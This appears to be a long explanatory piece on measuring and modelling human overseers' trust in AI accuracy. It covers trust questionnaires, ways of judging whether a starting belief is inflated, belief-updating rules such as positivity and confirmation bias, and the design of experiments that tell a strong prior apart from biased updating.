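Questionnaires measure general attitudes. A common one measures *propensity to trust machines* by asking people to rate statements such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" from 1 to 5. This propensity predicts starting beliefs to some extent. In the multi-task experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of this kind went with an expected accuracy about 8 percentage points higher. Such scales are useful for forming groups with similar expectations, but they are far too imprecise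 to replace asking an individual what they expect.

The link may also depend on the system. In one of the two studies in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, people with a higher propensity to trust machines consistently reported more trust in an AI only when the researchers had described it as performing well.

Other questionnaires measure the assumption that machines are near-perfect, which researchers call the *perfect automation schema*. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) write in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* that people commonly assume this when they know nothing about how a machine performs, and lose their blind faith in it once it makes an error. The scale has two parts: *high expectations*, with statements such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions", and *all-or-none thinking*, with statements such as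 "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

Of the questionnaire's two parts, high expectations are closer to a starting belief, while all-or-none thinking has more to do with how a belief changes. In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015) had people answer the questionnaire and then work with imperfect automated aids. All-or-none thinking predicted how far their trust fell after the aid made errors, and high expectations did not. *Trust in the Danger Zone* similarly links all-or-none thinking to lower trust in robots that assess threats. Someone who thinks this way may start with great faith in an AI and stop trusting it at the first visible mistake, so people who score high on both parts are not necessarily the ones who miss the most errors.

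The scale is also weak. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) gave it to 475 people online, and the answers within each part agreed too little with one another to meet the usual standard. The parts had consistency scores of 0.69 and 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.89 for propensity to trust. An updated scale by Gibson, Capiola and colleagues is more consistent, but it predicted people's views of a system's trustworthiness and their intention to rely on it only about as well as the old one.

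None of these questionnaires predicts well who will check an AI's work. Merritt and colleagues asked people how closely they would monitor a self-driving car, an autopilot and other systems when they were busy. The correlation with propensity to trust was only −0.15, so this trait explained about 2% of the differences between people. Attitudes to monitoring itself, such as agreeing that watching automation is a waste of time, correlated more strongly, at −0.38. But even that result concerns what people said they would do, and in the 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people with high complacency scores detected more failures than the others.

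Converting questionnaire scores directly into a starting belief is therefore a mistake. *CRiDiT* (2026), a system for testing trust calibration, does this by averaging a person's answers, sorting the result into low, medium or high trust, and assigning less uncertainty to higher trust. These fixed rules can't represent someone whose trust is high but tentative. The average also includes questions about privacy concerns and dislike of risk without reversing their scores, so a more worried person is rated as more trusting.

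### Deciding whether the belief is inflated

To find out whether a starting belief is inflated, the tester compares it with the AI's measured accuracy on the same kind of task. To measure that accuracy, the tester should sample the outputs the overseer will see, from the same version of the AI, and have someone reliable mark each one right or wrong. The overseer and the marker must also agree on what counts as wrong, since one may treat clumsy wording as an error and the other may not.

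Whether an overseer's initial trust is inflated depends on the AI's accuracy on the tasks they will oversee, which a general benchmark score may not match. Suppose an AI gets 95% on a published coding test but only 80% on a company's own database scripts, and an overseer expects 90% on those scripts. The overseer looks cautious compared with the benchmark, but expects half as many errors as they will meet. The AI in the multi-task experiment was right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. A belief that it was 70% accurate would have been inflated for the first two tasks and too low for the third.

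Even a sample of 200 outputs leaves some doubt about the AI's accuracy. If 170 of them are right, the measured accuracy is 85%, and the true figure plausibly lies between about 79% and 90%. An overseer's expectation of 95% is above that range and therefore inflated, but an expectation of 88% is within it and may well be right.

For accurate systems, comparing expected and actual numbers of errors is more informative than comparing accuracy in percentage points. An overseer who expects 99.5% accuracy from an AI that achieves 98% is off by only 1.5 points, but the AI will make four times as many errors as the overseer expects.

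Testers shouldn't assume that they will find inflation. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites studies in which people underestimated the reliability of imperfect automation, possibly because they had expected perfection and gave each error too much weight. Group averages can also hide individual errors. If half of a team expects 95% accuracy and the other half expects 55%, the average of 75% may match the AI's accuracy even though every member is wrong. Testers should also record whether each person's estimate is too high or too low. Biswas and colleagues report that initial beliefs differed from the AI's accuracy by about 30 points on average, but this figure combines overestimates and underestimates.

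### Common mistakes in measuring beliefs

People often *round* to familiar numbers. As the table above shows, rounding to the nearest 5% can nearly double the apparent strength of a belief. It can also hide learning. In the multi-task experiment, about two-thirds of the belief reports did not change after feedback, but Biswas and colleagues point out that some of the people who gave them may have changed their minds too little to move the slider. But people do not always round. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, people's estimates of the chance that someone in a photograph was over 21 did not cluster at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. Asking for a count of errors in the next 100 or 1,000 outputs may encourage finer answers.

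Overseers may also say what makes them look good. Someone whose manager will read the answer may name a low figure to sound vigilant, or a high one to sound enthusiastic about the company's new tool. Anonymity helps, and so does a payment that rewards honesty. The tester can deduct (1−*r*)² from the payment if the AI's next output is right and *r*² if it is wrong, where *r* is the stated probability that it will be right. The average penalty is then always lowest for an honest answer. For someone who believes the probability is 0.80, it is 0.16 if they say so and about 0.18 if they claim 0.95.

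Each question should name the system, its version and the task, and preferably show a typical input. When a question asks about "AI" in general, the answers don't refer to any particular system. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people treated AI agents as a single intelligence even when they had evidence against this. "Of the next 100 database commands that this agent proposes, how many would do damage if you approved them?" is much more useful than "How accurate is AI at coding?"

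Finally, beliefs may *carry over* from another task or an earlier version. An engineer who gave up on an agent two versions ago, for example, may expect far too little of the current one. In the multi-task experiment, people who finished one task with a higher opinion of the AI also began the next with a higher one. This link mostly disappeared when the researchers compared each person only with themselves, so some people may have rated the AI highly on everything. Either way, the belief an overseer brings to a new task is part of their real starting belief, and the tester should measure it and ask where it came from.

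For the same reason, the tester can't recover a starting belief by questioning someone who has supervised the AI for six months. That person's present belief combines what they started with and what they have learned, and their memory of the first day is unlikely to be accurate. The tester should measure the overseer's belief before the overseer begins a new kind of task or receives a new version of the AI, and track it from there.

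## Models of how beliefs change as the AI succeeds and fails

Diagnosing an overseer's excess trust requires knowing both their starting belief and how that belief changes with each success and failure. Researchers describe this change with *updating rules*, formulas that turn the current belief and the latest outcome into the next belief. The rules differ in how far one failure moves a belief, and even more in where the belief ends up after hundreds of outcomes. Experience eventually corrects an inflated starting belief under some rules but never under others.

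In the formulas below, *m* is the accuracy the overseer currently expects and *r* is the AI's real accuracy. Most of the examples use an AI that is right 60% of the time and an overseer who starts with 8 imagined successes and 2 imagined failures, so *m* starts at 0.80.

### Bayesian counting, with and without forgetting

Under the benchmark rule, each outcome adds one to the success count or the failure count, and *m* is the success count divided by the total. The imagined outcomes stay fixed while the real ones accumulate, so *m* approaches *r* from any starting point. After 50 outcomes, 30 of them successes, the overseer in the example expects a success rate of 38/60, or 0.63. After 500 outcomes with the same proportion of successes, the overseer expects 308/510, or 0.60.

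To allow for an AI that changes, we can give older outcomes less weight. Before adding each new outcome, the overseer multiplies both counts by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.95. The total then settles at 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, so the overseer judges the AI on roughly its last few dozen outputs. This forgetting also weakens a strong starting belief. Anna, who began with 80 imagined successes and 20 failures, still expected a success rate of 0.73 after 50 outcomes. With this much forgetting, she would expect about 0.66. But her belief would never settle and would keep moving around 0.60, typically by about 0.08 in either direction.

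Leong and Zaki use a more elaborate version in *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* to study how people learn about financial advisers. The learner in their Bayesian model also estimates how erratic an adviser is, and gives recent predictions more weight when the adviser alternates quickly between being right and wrong.

In some models, the starting expectation never fades. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe one by Akash and colleagues in which trust moves at each step towards the latest experience, the average of past trust, and a fixed expectation that the person brought to the session. In the long run, trust settles between experience and expectation. If experience has three times the weight of expectation, someone who expected 0.90 from an AI that is right 60% of the time will settle at about 0.68. This person may look like a biased learner because their trust is still too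 high after hundreds of failures, but the model weights successes and failures equally, so the whole error comes from the starting expectation.

### Conservatism

A conservative overseer covers only part of the Bayesian distance:

new *m* = old *m* + *c* × (Bayesian *m* − old *m*).

The slope *c* is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule and 0 for someone who never learns. With a slope of 0.5, the first failure lowers the overseer's belief from 0.80 to 0.76 instead of 0.73.

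Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, estimated such a slope from 27 people's beliefs about their own future. For each of 80 misfortunes, such as cancer or car theft, participants estimated their own risk, saw how common the misfortune supposedly was, and then estimated their risk again. The average slope was 0.61. A second setting in the model, which averaged 0.07, raised the slope for good news and lowered it for bad news. People therefore moved about 68% of the way to the Bayesian estimate after good news and 54% after bad news. These figures may not apply to overseers, because people care more about getting cancer than about an AI's error rate. But they show that one person can be conservative and also treat good and bad news differently.

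Conservatism alone slows learning but doesn't change the belief the overseer eventually reaches. With a slope of 0.5, the overseer in the example would expect about 0.68 after 50 outcomes and 0.63 after 500, compared with 0.63 and 0.60 under Bayes' rule. A conservative overseer who started too low would correct their estimate just as slowly, so conservatism can prolong an inflated belief but can't create one.

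Underreaction to outcomes is easy to confuse with a strong starting belief. After the first outcome, an overseer who has a starting strength of 10 and updates half as much as Bayes' rule requires (a slope of 0.5) changes their belief exactly as much as a perfectly Bayesian overseer with a starting strength of 21.

### Unequal weights for successes and failures

In Guo and Yang's trust model, a success adds a weight *w*_s to the success count and a failure adds a weight *w*_f to the failure count. If both weights are 1, this is Bayesian counting. If *w*_s is larger, the overseer has a positivity bias, and if *w*_f is larger, a negativity bias. In the long run the starting counts no longer matter and *m* settles at

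*r* × *w*_s / (*r* × *w*_s + (1 − *r*) × *w*_f).

Ben, who counts only every second failure, has a *w*_s of 1 and a *w*_f of 0.5. For an AI that is right 60% of the time, the formula gives 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75, which is why his estimate stayed near 0.75 however many outputs he saw. Even an accurate starting belief would not have prevented this.

If an AI is right 99% of the time, someone with Ben's weights will come to expect it to be right 99.5% of the time, and so to make only half as many errors as it does.

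The review by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues swaps this rule's two cases for the failure count, so that the count grows after each success and stays the same after each failure. Belief would then settle at *w*_s/(*w*_s + *w*_f), however accurate the AI was. Guo and Yang's own paper has the cases right, so it is the better source for the rule.

A positivity-biased overseer often reacts more to failures than to successes. With starting counts of 8 and 2 and Ben's weights, a success raises *m* from 0.80 to 0.82, while a failure lowers it to 8/10.5, or 0.76. The failure moves the belief about twice as far even though it counts half as much. A visible drop in trust after an error therefore does not prove that the overseer gave the error its full weight.

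Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people who rated their trust after each of 100 trials with drones that looked for threats in images. Most had a larger failure weight than success weight. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, applied the same model to 130 people who worked with a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. They sorted participants into three groups by how much they trusted the detector and how well the model predicted their ratings.

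| Group | People | Average starting counts | *w*_s | *w*_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 232 and 128 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 72 and 335 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 4 and 3 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

We can put these averages into the long-run formula to estimate roughly where trust would settle. With a detector that is right 66% of the time, it would settle at about 0.70 for the Bayesian decision makers and about 0.11 for the disbelievers. The disbelievers both started with little trust, about 0.18, and gave each failure 15 times the weight of a success. The oscillators' ratings swung so much that the model described them poorly.

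Participants rated how much they *trusted* the detector, on a scale from not at all to absolutely, so a rating of 0.11 doesn't mean that the person expected 11% accuracy. Someone may reasonably put little trust in a detector that is wrong a third of the time. The starting counts also can't be read directly as numbers of outcomes, because each real outcome adds more or less than one. Doubling both starting counts and both weights leaves *m* unchanged, so the tester has to divide the total starting count by the typical weight to get the strength of a starting belief. For the Bayesian decision makers, that is 360 divided by about 2, or the equivalent of roughly 180 real outcomes.

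### Error-driven learning

Psychologists often use a simpler rule that needs no counts. After each outcome, the learner moves a fixed fraction of the way from the current belief towards what just happened. This is known as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, after two psychologists who studied conditioning in animals. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* gives the version with separate rates for good and bad outcomes:

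after a success, new *m* = *m* + *α*_W × (1 − *m*)

after a failure, new *m* = *m* + *α*_L × (0 − *m*).

With rates of 0.10 for successes and 0.05 for failures, a success raises a belief of 0.80 to 0.82 and a failure lowers it to 0.76. To find the long-run value, we look for the belief at which the average rise equals the average fall:

*r* × *α*_W × (1 − *m*) = (1 − *r*) × *α*_L × *m*.

Solving for *m* gives *r* × *α*_W / (*r* × *α*_W + (1 − *r*) × *α*_L), which is the unequal-weights formula with learning rates in place of weights. If the AI is right 60% of the time, these rates again give 0.75.

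The two rules make the same first update and lead to the same belief on average, but they respond differently to later outcomes. Under Bayesian counting, a failure after 500 outcomes lowers Ben's belief by only about 0.001 because it is one outcome among hundreds. Under the error-driven rule, the same failure lowers a belief of 0.75 by nearly 0.04, as much as it would have on the first day. If the two learning rates are equal, the error-driven rule is the same as Bayesian counting with forgetting, once the total count has settled. A rate of 0.05 corresponds to multiplying the old counts by 0.95.

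This simplicity makes the two faults harder to separate. The rule has no setting for the strength of the starting belief, so it can only reproduce a strong one with a low learning rate. A tester who relies on it may mistake a fair learner who started with a strong belief for a slow learner.

*Three heads are better than two* cites a proof by Cazé and van der Meer that learners with unequal learning rates can do better than unbiased ones in simple choice tasks, because the bias can push the estimated values of good and bad options further apart. That helps someone who only has to pick the better option. A distorted estimate does more harm to an overseer, who has to know how often the AI is wrong to decide whether a check is worthwhile.

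### Leong and Zaki's confirmation-bias rule

Under the rules so far, overseers treat a failure the same way whether they think well or badly of the AI. Leong and Zaki wanted a rule in which people explain away whatever contradicts their current opinion, so they modified Bayes' rule by changing the probability of the observed outcome under each possible accuracy.

Suppose an overseer expects an AI to be 80% accurate and then sees it make an error. Two of the possible accuracies are 30% and 80%. An AI that is 30% accurate errs with probability 0.7, and one that is 80% accurate errs with probability 0.2. Under Bayes' rule, the error multiplies the odds of 30% accuracy against 80% accuracy by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5.

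Leong and Zaki's rule first calculates a discount, *b* = |*m* − 0.5|. (This *b* has nothing to do with the failure count.) When *m* is above 0.5, the probability of an observed error becomes

*b* × P(success) + (1 − *b*) × P(error).

Here *b* is 0.3. For an AI that is 30% accurate, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. For one that is 80% accurate, it gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The error now favours 30% accuracy over 80% by only 0.58/0.38, or about 1.5 to 1. The overseer reasons as if there were a 30% chance that the recorded error had really been a success.

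When *m* is above 0.5, the overseer gives successes full weight and discounts errors. One success favours "80% accurate" over "30% accurate" by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. If the overseer sees one success and one error, and *b* stays at about 0.3, the pair favours the higher accuracy by about 1.75 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the same pair favours the lower accuracy by about 1.3 to 1. When *m* is below 0.5, the overseer gives errors full weight and discounts successes. When *m* is exactly 0.5, the discount is zero and the rule is the same as Bayes' rule.

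The long-run result depends on where the belief starts. If the overseer forgets nothing and the AI is right half the time, a firm belief above 0.75 rises towards 1, while one between 0.5 and 0.75 slowly falls back to 0.5. If the AI is right 60% of the time, every firm belief above 0.5 rises towards 1, even a correct belief of 0.60, while a firm belief below about 0.15 falls towards 0. When the belief is near 1, the discount is close to 0.5, which makes an error almost equally probable under every accuracy, so the error carries almost no information.

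The rule exaggerates even a correct belief about a moderately good AI, which qualifies a claim by Leong and Zaki. They argue that confirmation bias produces no systematic error unless people start out optimistic, and that people with well-calibrated expectations will stay fairly accurate. Errors in the two directions do balance out when people start out neutral about an adviser who is right half the time. Leong and Zaki's version of the rule includes forgetting, which keeps beliefs from becoming this firm.

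The rule also needs care when the AI is very accurate. Leong and Zaki's advisers predicted whether a stock would rise or fall, so 0.5 meant guessing, which made it a natural dividing line between a good and a bad opinion. An engineer who expects a coding agent to be right 95% of the time may consider that a poor record, but it counts as a very high opinion under the rule, which sets *b* to 0.45. An error then favours "80% accurate" over "95% accurate" by only 1.03 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 under Bayes' rule. Engineers seem unlikely to ignore errors so completely. For overseers of accurate systems, the dividing line should probably be the accuracy they consider normal for such a system.

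### No change until the evidence passes a threshold

Some people may hold on to a belief until the evidence against it becomes too strong to ignore, then change it all at once. A simple version is that the overseer keeps the same *m* until the AI has made *k* more errors than expected, and then switches to what Bayes' rule prescribes. The excess grows by *m* − *r* per output on average, so the change comes after about

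*k* / (*m* − *r*) outputs.

Suppose the threshold *k* is 5 excess errors. An overseer who expects 80% accuracy from an AI that achieves 60% will change their mind after about 25 outputs. If the AI achieves 75%, it takes about 100. An overseer who expects 99% from an AI that achieves 98% will need about 500 outputs, and in that time the AI will make about 10 errors instead of the expected 5. This rule predicts that people correct large overestimates quickly and small ones very slowly. If the overseer also forgets old errors, a small overestimate can last indefinitely, because the excess may never reach the threshold.

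The closest published models are the step functions that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review. In one, by Monir Rabby and colleagues, a person supervises a robot that sorts coloured cubes. Trust is zero while the robot's performance is below a small fraction of the person's own. Above that, trust stays at a low constant value until performance reaches a second threshold, then rises smoothly to its maximum. These thresholds apply to the robot's current performance rather than to accumulated evidence, so the model captures the flat stretches in trust but not the wait for enough errors to accumulate before trust changes.

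In the multi-task experiment, many belief reports did not change after feedback. A threshold could explain this, but so could rounding.

### Why positivity bias and confirmation bias are different

Researchers often use "positivity bias" and "confirmation bias" for the same pattern. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* calls a higher learning rate for better-than-expected outcomes an "optimistic confirmation bias", while *Three heads are better than two* attributes the same difference in rates to "positivity biases". The two are easy to confuse because people in these experiments choose the option they think is best, so a good result is both welcome and a confirmation that they were right. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux, however, distinguish a tendency to conclude that an option pays off from a tendency to conclude that one chose correctly.

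The two biases have different effects when the overseer's opinion of the AI is neutral or low. Suppose several overseers start with a neutral opinion, as if they had already seen the AI succeed once and fail once. Each then sees three successes and three failures, but some see the successes first and others see the failures first.

| Updating rule | Three successes, then three failures | Three failures, then three successes |
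|---|---|---|
| Bayesian counting | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conservatism, slope of 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Positivity bias, each failure counts half | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Error-driven learning, both rates 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Confirmation bias, no forgetting | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Positivity bias inflates trust by the same amount whether the three successes or the three failures come first. Under confirmation bias, the same six outcomes produce a high or low opinion of the AI depending on which came first. After three successes, the overseer expects a success rate of 0.80 and starts to discount the failures, while after three failures, the overseer expects 0.20 and discounts the successes. Order also matters a little under two of the other rules. Error-driven learners give more weight to the latest outcomes. Conservative learners give slightly more weight to the earliest, because their steps shrink as outcomes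 accumulate and later outcomes never fully offset the first ones.

Under confirmation bias, early luck can determine whether an overseer comes to trust or distrust an AI. If an AI is right half the time, one overseer in eight will see it succeed on the first three outputs, and another one in eight will see it fail on all three. Both may then hold firm and opposite opinions of the same AI, although neither began with an inflated belief. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) uses a mathematical model to show that people who misread new evidence as support for what they already think become overconfident, and may become nearly certain of something false. *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) reports that first impressions and confirmation bias have a widespread and significant economic impact in the market for financial advice.

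A low starting belief separates positivity bias from confirmation bias most clearly. Suppose two overseers are firmly convinced that an AI is right only 10% of the time, when it is actually right 60% of the time. If one has Ben's positivity bias, his belief will rise past the truth and settle at 75%, and he will start to miss errors. If the other follows the confirmation-bias rule without forgetting, she will discount the AI's successes and her belief will sink further. She will keep checking nearly everything, so her mistake will waste her employer's time rather than let errors through.

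## Designing a test that can tell the two faults apart

Anna and Ben had different faults but almost the same opinion of an AI after 50 outputs. To tell the faults apart, the tester has to track each person's opinion over many outcomes and choose those outcomes so that the two faults lead to different results. The tester also has to check that the analysis wouldn't find a bias in someone who has none.

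### One measurement of trust is not enough

Suppose an AI is right half the time. Overseer A starts with a belief equivalent to having seen 8 successes and 2 failures, which implies an accuracy of 0.80, far too high, but gives every outcome full weight. Overseer B starts with a belief equivalent to having seen 1 success and 1 failure, which implies the correct accuracy of 0.50, but gives each failure only half weight.

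| Outcomes seen, half of them failures | Overseer A expects | Overseer B expects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 0.67 |

After 12 outcomes, both expect an accuracy of exactly 7/11. A tester who measured their trust only at that point would see no difference, although A's trust is falling towards the AI's true accuracy and B's is rising away from it.

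Adding a measurement at the start can separate A from B, but doesn't always. Take a fair overseer who starts at 80 and 20, and another who starts at 8 and 2 and counts failures at half weight. Both expect 0.80 at the start, and after 50 outcomes their expectations are still close, at 0.70 and 0.69. A test can tell them apart only by measuring the strength of the starting belief or by recording many more outcomes. After 500 outcomes, the fair overseer expects 0.55 and the other expects 0.67.

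### How a wrong starting point creates a false bias

Many analysts don't measure the starting belief at all. They assume a neutral one and estimate the learning from there, which can produce a bias out of nothing. After two successes and two failures, A expects 10/14, or 0.71. An analyst who assumes that A started at 1 and 1 will look for the failure weight *w* that explains this figure:

(1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 1 + 2*w*) = 10/14.

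The analyst gets *w* = 0.1 and wrongly concludes that A counts failures at one tenth of their proper weight, when A has counted every failure in full.

The mistake shrinks with more outcomes. The same analyst would estimate A's failure weight at 0.45 after 10 outcomes, 0.81 after 50 and 0.98 after 500. But if A had a strong starting belief of 80 and 20, the estimate would still be only 0.82 after 500 outcomes. An analyst can just as easily make the opposite mistake. One who assumes that everyone counts fairly, and that starting beliefs have a strength of 10, would infer after 10 outcomes that B's starting belief was 0.76 when it was 0.50.

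Psychologists have met this problem in experiments on reward learning. Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, point out that most recent studies fixed everyone's starting expectation at zero or at the middle of the scale, assuming its influence would fade over enough trials. They had 27 people choose repeatedly between two symbols that paid out with fixed probabilities, for 32 trials per pair. Another 29 people chose between slot machines whose odds drifted, for 100 trials per condition. The researchers then fitted the error-driven rule, with separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes. When they fixed the starting expectation at the middle of the scale, the two rates in the first experiment did not differ significantly. When they let it vary from person to person, the model fitted better, and people learned faster from bad outcomes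 than from good ones.

Ni and colleagues also simulated 1,050 groups of 30 learners with known settings. Learners who started below the assumed 0.5 appeared to favour good outcomes more than they did, and those who started above it appeared to favour bad ones. The reverse happened to A, whose high starting belief made failures seem to count too little.

The direction differs because the analyst who misjudged A knew how high A's belief was, while Ni and colleagues saw only which option people chose. Choices depend on how far an outcome moves the value of one option relative to the other. A fair learner who starts at 0.80 and moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome drops by 0.08 after a failure and rises by 0.02 after a success. An analyst who assumes a start of 0.50 needs a learning rate of 0.16 for failures and 0.04 for successes to produce the same changes, so failures seem to count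 four times as much as successes. The same wrong assumption can therefore suggest either bias, depending on whether the analyst records stated beliefs or choices.

Some of the fitted starting expectations in this work are hard to take literally. For slot machines that either paid out or paid nothing, they averaged 0.009, which would mean people expected the machines to almost never pay. A very low starting value makes a model stay with the first option that pays, so the low estimates may partly reflect a habit of repeating choices, which none of the models included.

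Zhou, Guo and Yu (2020), in *Devaluation of Unchosen Options*, found a similar confusion in data that other researchers had used as evidence of a positivity bias. In those data, 49 people each made 96 choices between options that paid out 25% or 75% of the time. The original analysis fixed the starting expectation at 0.5. Zhou and colleagues instead fitted a Bayesian model in which payouts may change, so the estimate for any unchosen option drifts back towards a general expectation. That expectation averaged 0.19, although the true average was 0.50, and the model explained the choices better for 40 of the 49 people. The researchers then simulated people who learned in this way, with no bias towards good outcomes. The original kind of analysis still found a bias in the simulated choices, with a learning rate of 0.34 for good outcomes and 0.11 for bad ones.

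The experiment in Stankevicius, Huys and colleagues (2014), *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward*, is a better model for testing overseers. The researchers showed 51 people abstract patterns, each followed by a full or an empty treasure chest. After about four views of a pattern, people chose between it and a square with a stated chance of reward. As with the lottery tickets described earlier, choosing against a known probability reveals how likely a person thinks a reward is. People only watched the outcomes, so their choices didn't affect what they learned.

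Participants who scored high on an optimism questionnaire started with higher expectations, averaging 0.47 compared with 0.33 for the pessimists. Optimism correlated with the fitted starting belief (0.44) but not with how people weighed successes or failures. When another 50 people saw each pattern about ten times, the correlation fell to 0.01. Optimism in this task therefore behaved like a starting belief that experience corrects. However, the second group also saw each pattern's outcomes together instead of mixed with others, which may have made the outcomes easier to remember. Participants also had no stake in the patterns, whereas an engineer may want a favourite coding agent to be good.

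### The dispute over optimistic updating

Psychologists still disagree about whether people learn more from good news than from bad, and much of the argument is about biases that the test itself creates. In the usual experiment, described earlier, people revise estimates of their own risks after learning how common each misfortune is. Many studies have found that people revise their estimates more after good news. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that this pattern is a statistical artefact. They found no optimistic updating in their own five experiments, and concluded that nobody yet had a robust test for it.

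One difficulty is deciding what counts as good news. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017), which argues that the bias is real, gives the example of someone who puts their own risk of being robbed at 10% and the average person's at 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. The experiment treats this as bad news because 30% is more than 10%, but it is really good news because the average is lower than the person thought. If their odds stay in the same proportion to the average person's, their own estimate should fall to about 7%. An analyst would score that correct change as a refusal to accept bad news. Garrett and Sharot reply that such cases are few, and that two earlier studies still found the bias after sorting the news correctly.

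They also show that unbiased people can look biased when most of the events are rare. If the true figure is 10%, an estimate can be up to 90 points too high but at most 10 points too low, so there is more room to move down than up. In their simulations, each imaginary person picked a first estimate at random, saw the true figure, and moved to a random point between the two. With the mostly rare events that Shah and colleagues had used, all 1,000 simulated experiments showed a significant bias. With events centred on 50%, only 5% did, the rate expected by chance.

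Garrett and Sharot then gave 142 people a list of everyday events whose probabilities centred on 50%. For unpleasant events, people changed their estimates by an average of 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad. For pleasant events, the figures were 8.7 and 7.8. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux compared people's changes with a Bayesian benchmark, which made the bias look larger. Their participants moved 1.1 points further after good news than after bad, but under Bayes' rule they should have moved 0.9 points further after bad news.

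The critics responded by testing events that are neither good nor bad, such as the next passing car being black (Medical Xpress, 2021). Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, tested 300 people on such events in three experiments and still found lopsided updating, which optimism can't explain. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, repeated the test with 100 people and found no lopsided updating. They also criticised Burton and colleagues for skipping basic checks on their models, including parameter recovery. The replication database FORRT, in its entry *Optimism where there is none*, lists Garrett and Sharot's study as the only attempt to repeat the work, and as a failed one. But Garrett and Sharot are parties to the dispute, and they used different events and a different answer scale, so their result doesn't show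 that the original design is free of artefacts.

The bias may be real but depend heavily on the setting. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* found the bias in people tested outside the pandemic, but it faded in those tested during the pandemic. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* instead reports widespread conservatism.

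Overseers learn about a machine from repeated outcomes, so the confusion between one's own risk and the average risk doesn't arise. But an overseer who expects 95% accuracy can lower that estimate much further than they can raise it, so the tester should compare each change with the Bayesian benchmark for that overseer.

### Choosing what the overseers see

If the test uses only one level of accuracy, a slow learner and a biased one can look alike. The solution is to use several levels, some above the overseer's starting belief and some below it. After 50 outcomes, A and B would expect the following:

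| AI's real accuracy | Overseer A expects | Overseer B expects |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.93 |

A's estimates all err towards the starting belief of 0.80, so A overrates the two poor AIs and slightly underrates the good one, whereas B overrates all three. A conservative overseer would show the same pattern as A, only more strongly, so testing at several levels rules out generally slow learning as the explanation for B's errors. Each level needs a different AI or a different kind of task. The tester should also vary the order, because opinions may carry over from one AI or task to the next.

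Overseers should see the outcome of every case, whether or not they would have approved it. This rules out selective feedback.

It also helps if overseers make no approval decisions during the test. People tend to repeat their earlier choices whatever the results, which psychologists call *perseveration*. An overseer who approves out of habit will go on approving after a failure, just like someone who gives failures too little weight. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, show that using a model without a setting for repetition can make learning look unequal when it isn't. In their simulations, they could identify the true cause by using a model with both repetition and unequal learning rates.

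That may not be enough. *Learning asymmetry or perseveration* reports critical flaws both in models that control for repetition and in the behavioural signs researchers have used instead. In the first version of that work, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) found that some reported confirmation biases were fragile and others robust, even when they combined studies. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) argues that the bias is real, reporting that it appeared consistently in experiments with free and forced choices. A tester can avoid most of this argument by showing overseers the outcomes and asking only what they now expect. The response field should start blank each time, because a slider left at its last position encourages people to repeat their previous answer.

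Long sequences reduce the effect of errors in measuring the starting belief. Suppose the tester correctly finds that A starts at 0.80 but estimates the strength of that belief as 5 when it is actually 10. A would then seem to count failures at 0.77 of their proper weight after 10 outcomes, and at 0.91 after 50. If the tester estimates the strength as 20, those figures become 1.46 and 1.18. Fifty outcomes are therefore a reasonable minimum for a starting belief of ordinary strength, and a very strong belief needs hundreds of outcomes.

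Changing the AI's accuracy midway through the test separates explanations that can't be told apart when accuracy stays constant. In the example below, the AI gets 15 of the first 30 outputs right and 27 of the next 30, with the errors spread evenly through each half. All the overseers expect an accuracy of 0.80 at the start.

| How the overseer learns | Expects after 30 outputs | Expects after 60 outputs |
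|---|---|---|
| Fairly, from 8 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Fairly, from 80 and 20 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Conservatively, from 8 and 2, with a slope of 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| By the error-driven rule, both rates 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| From 8 and 2, counting failures at half weight | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The overseer who discounts failures looks much like the one with the strong starting belief after 30 outputs, and like the error-driven learner after 60. The error-driven learner's high trust at that point is a reasonable response to an AI that has improved. No two rows match at both points.

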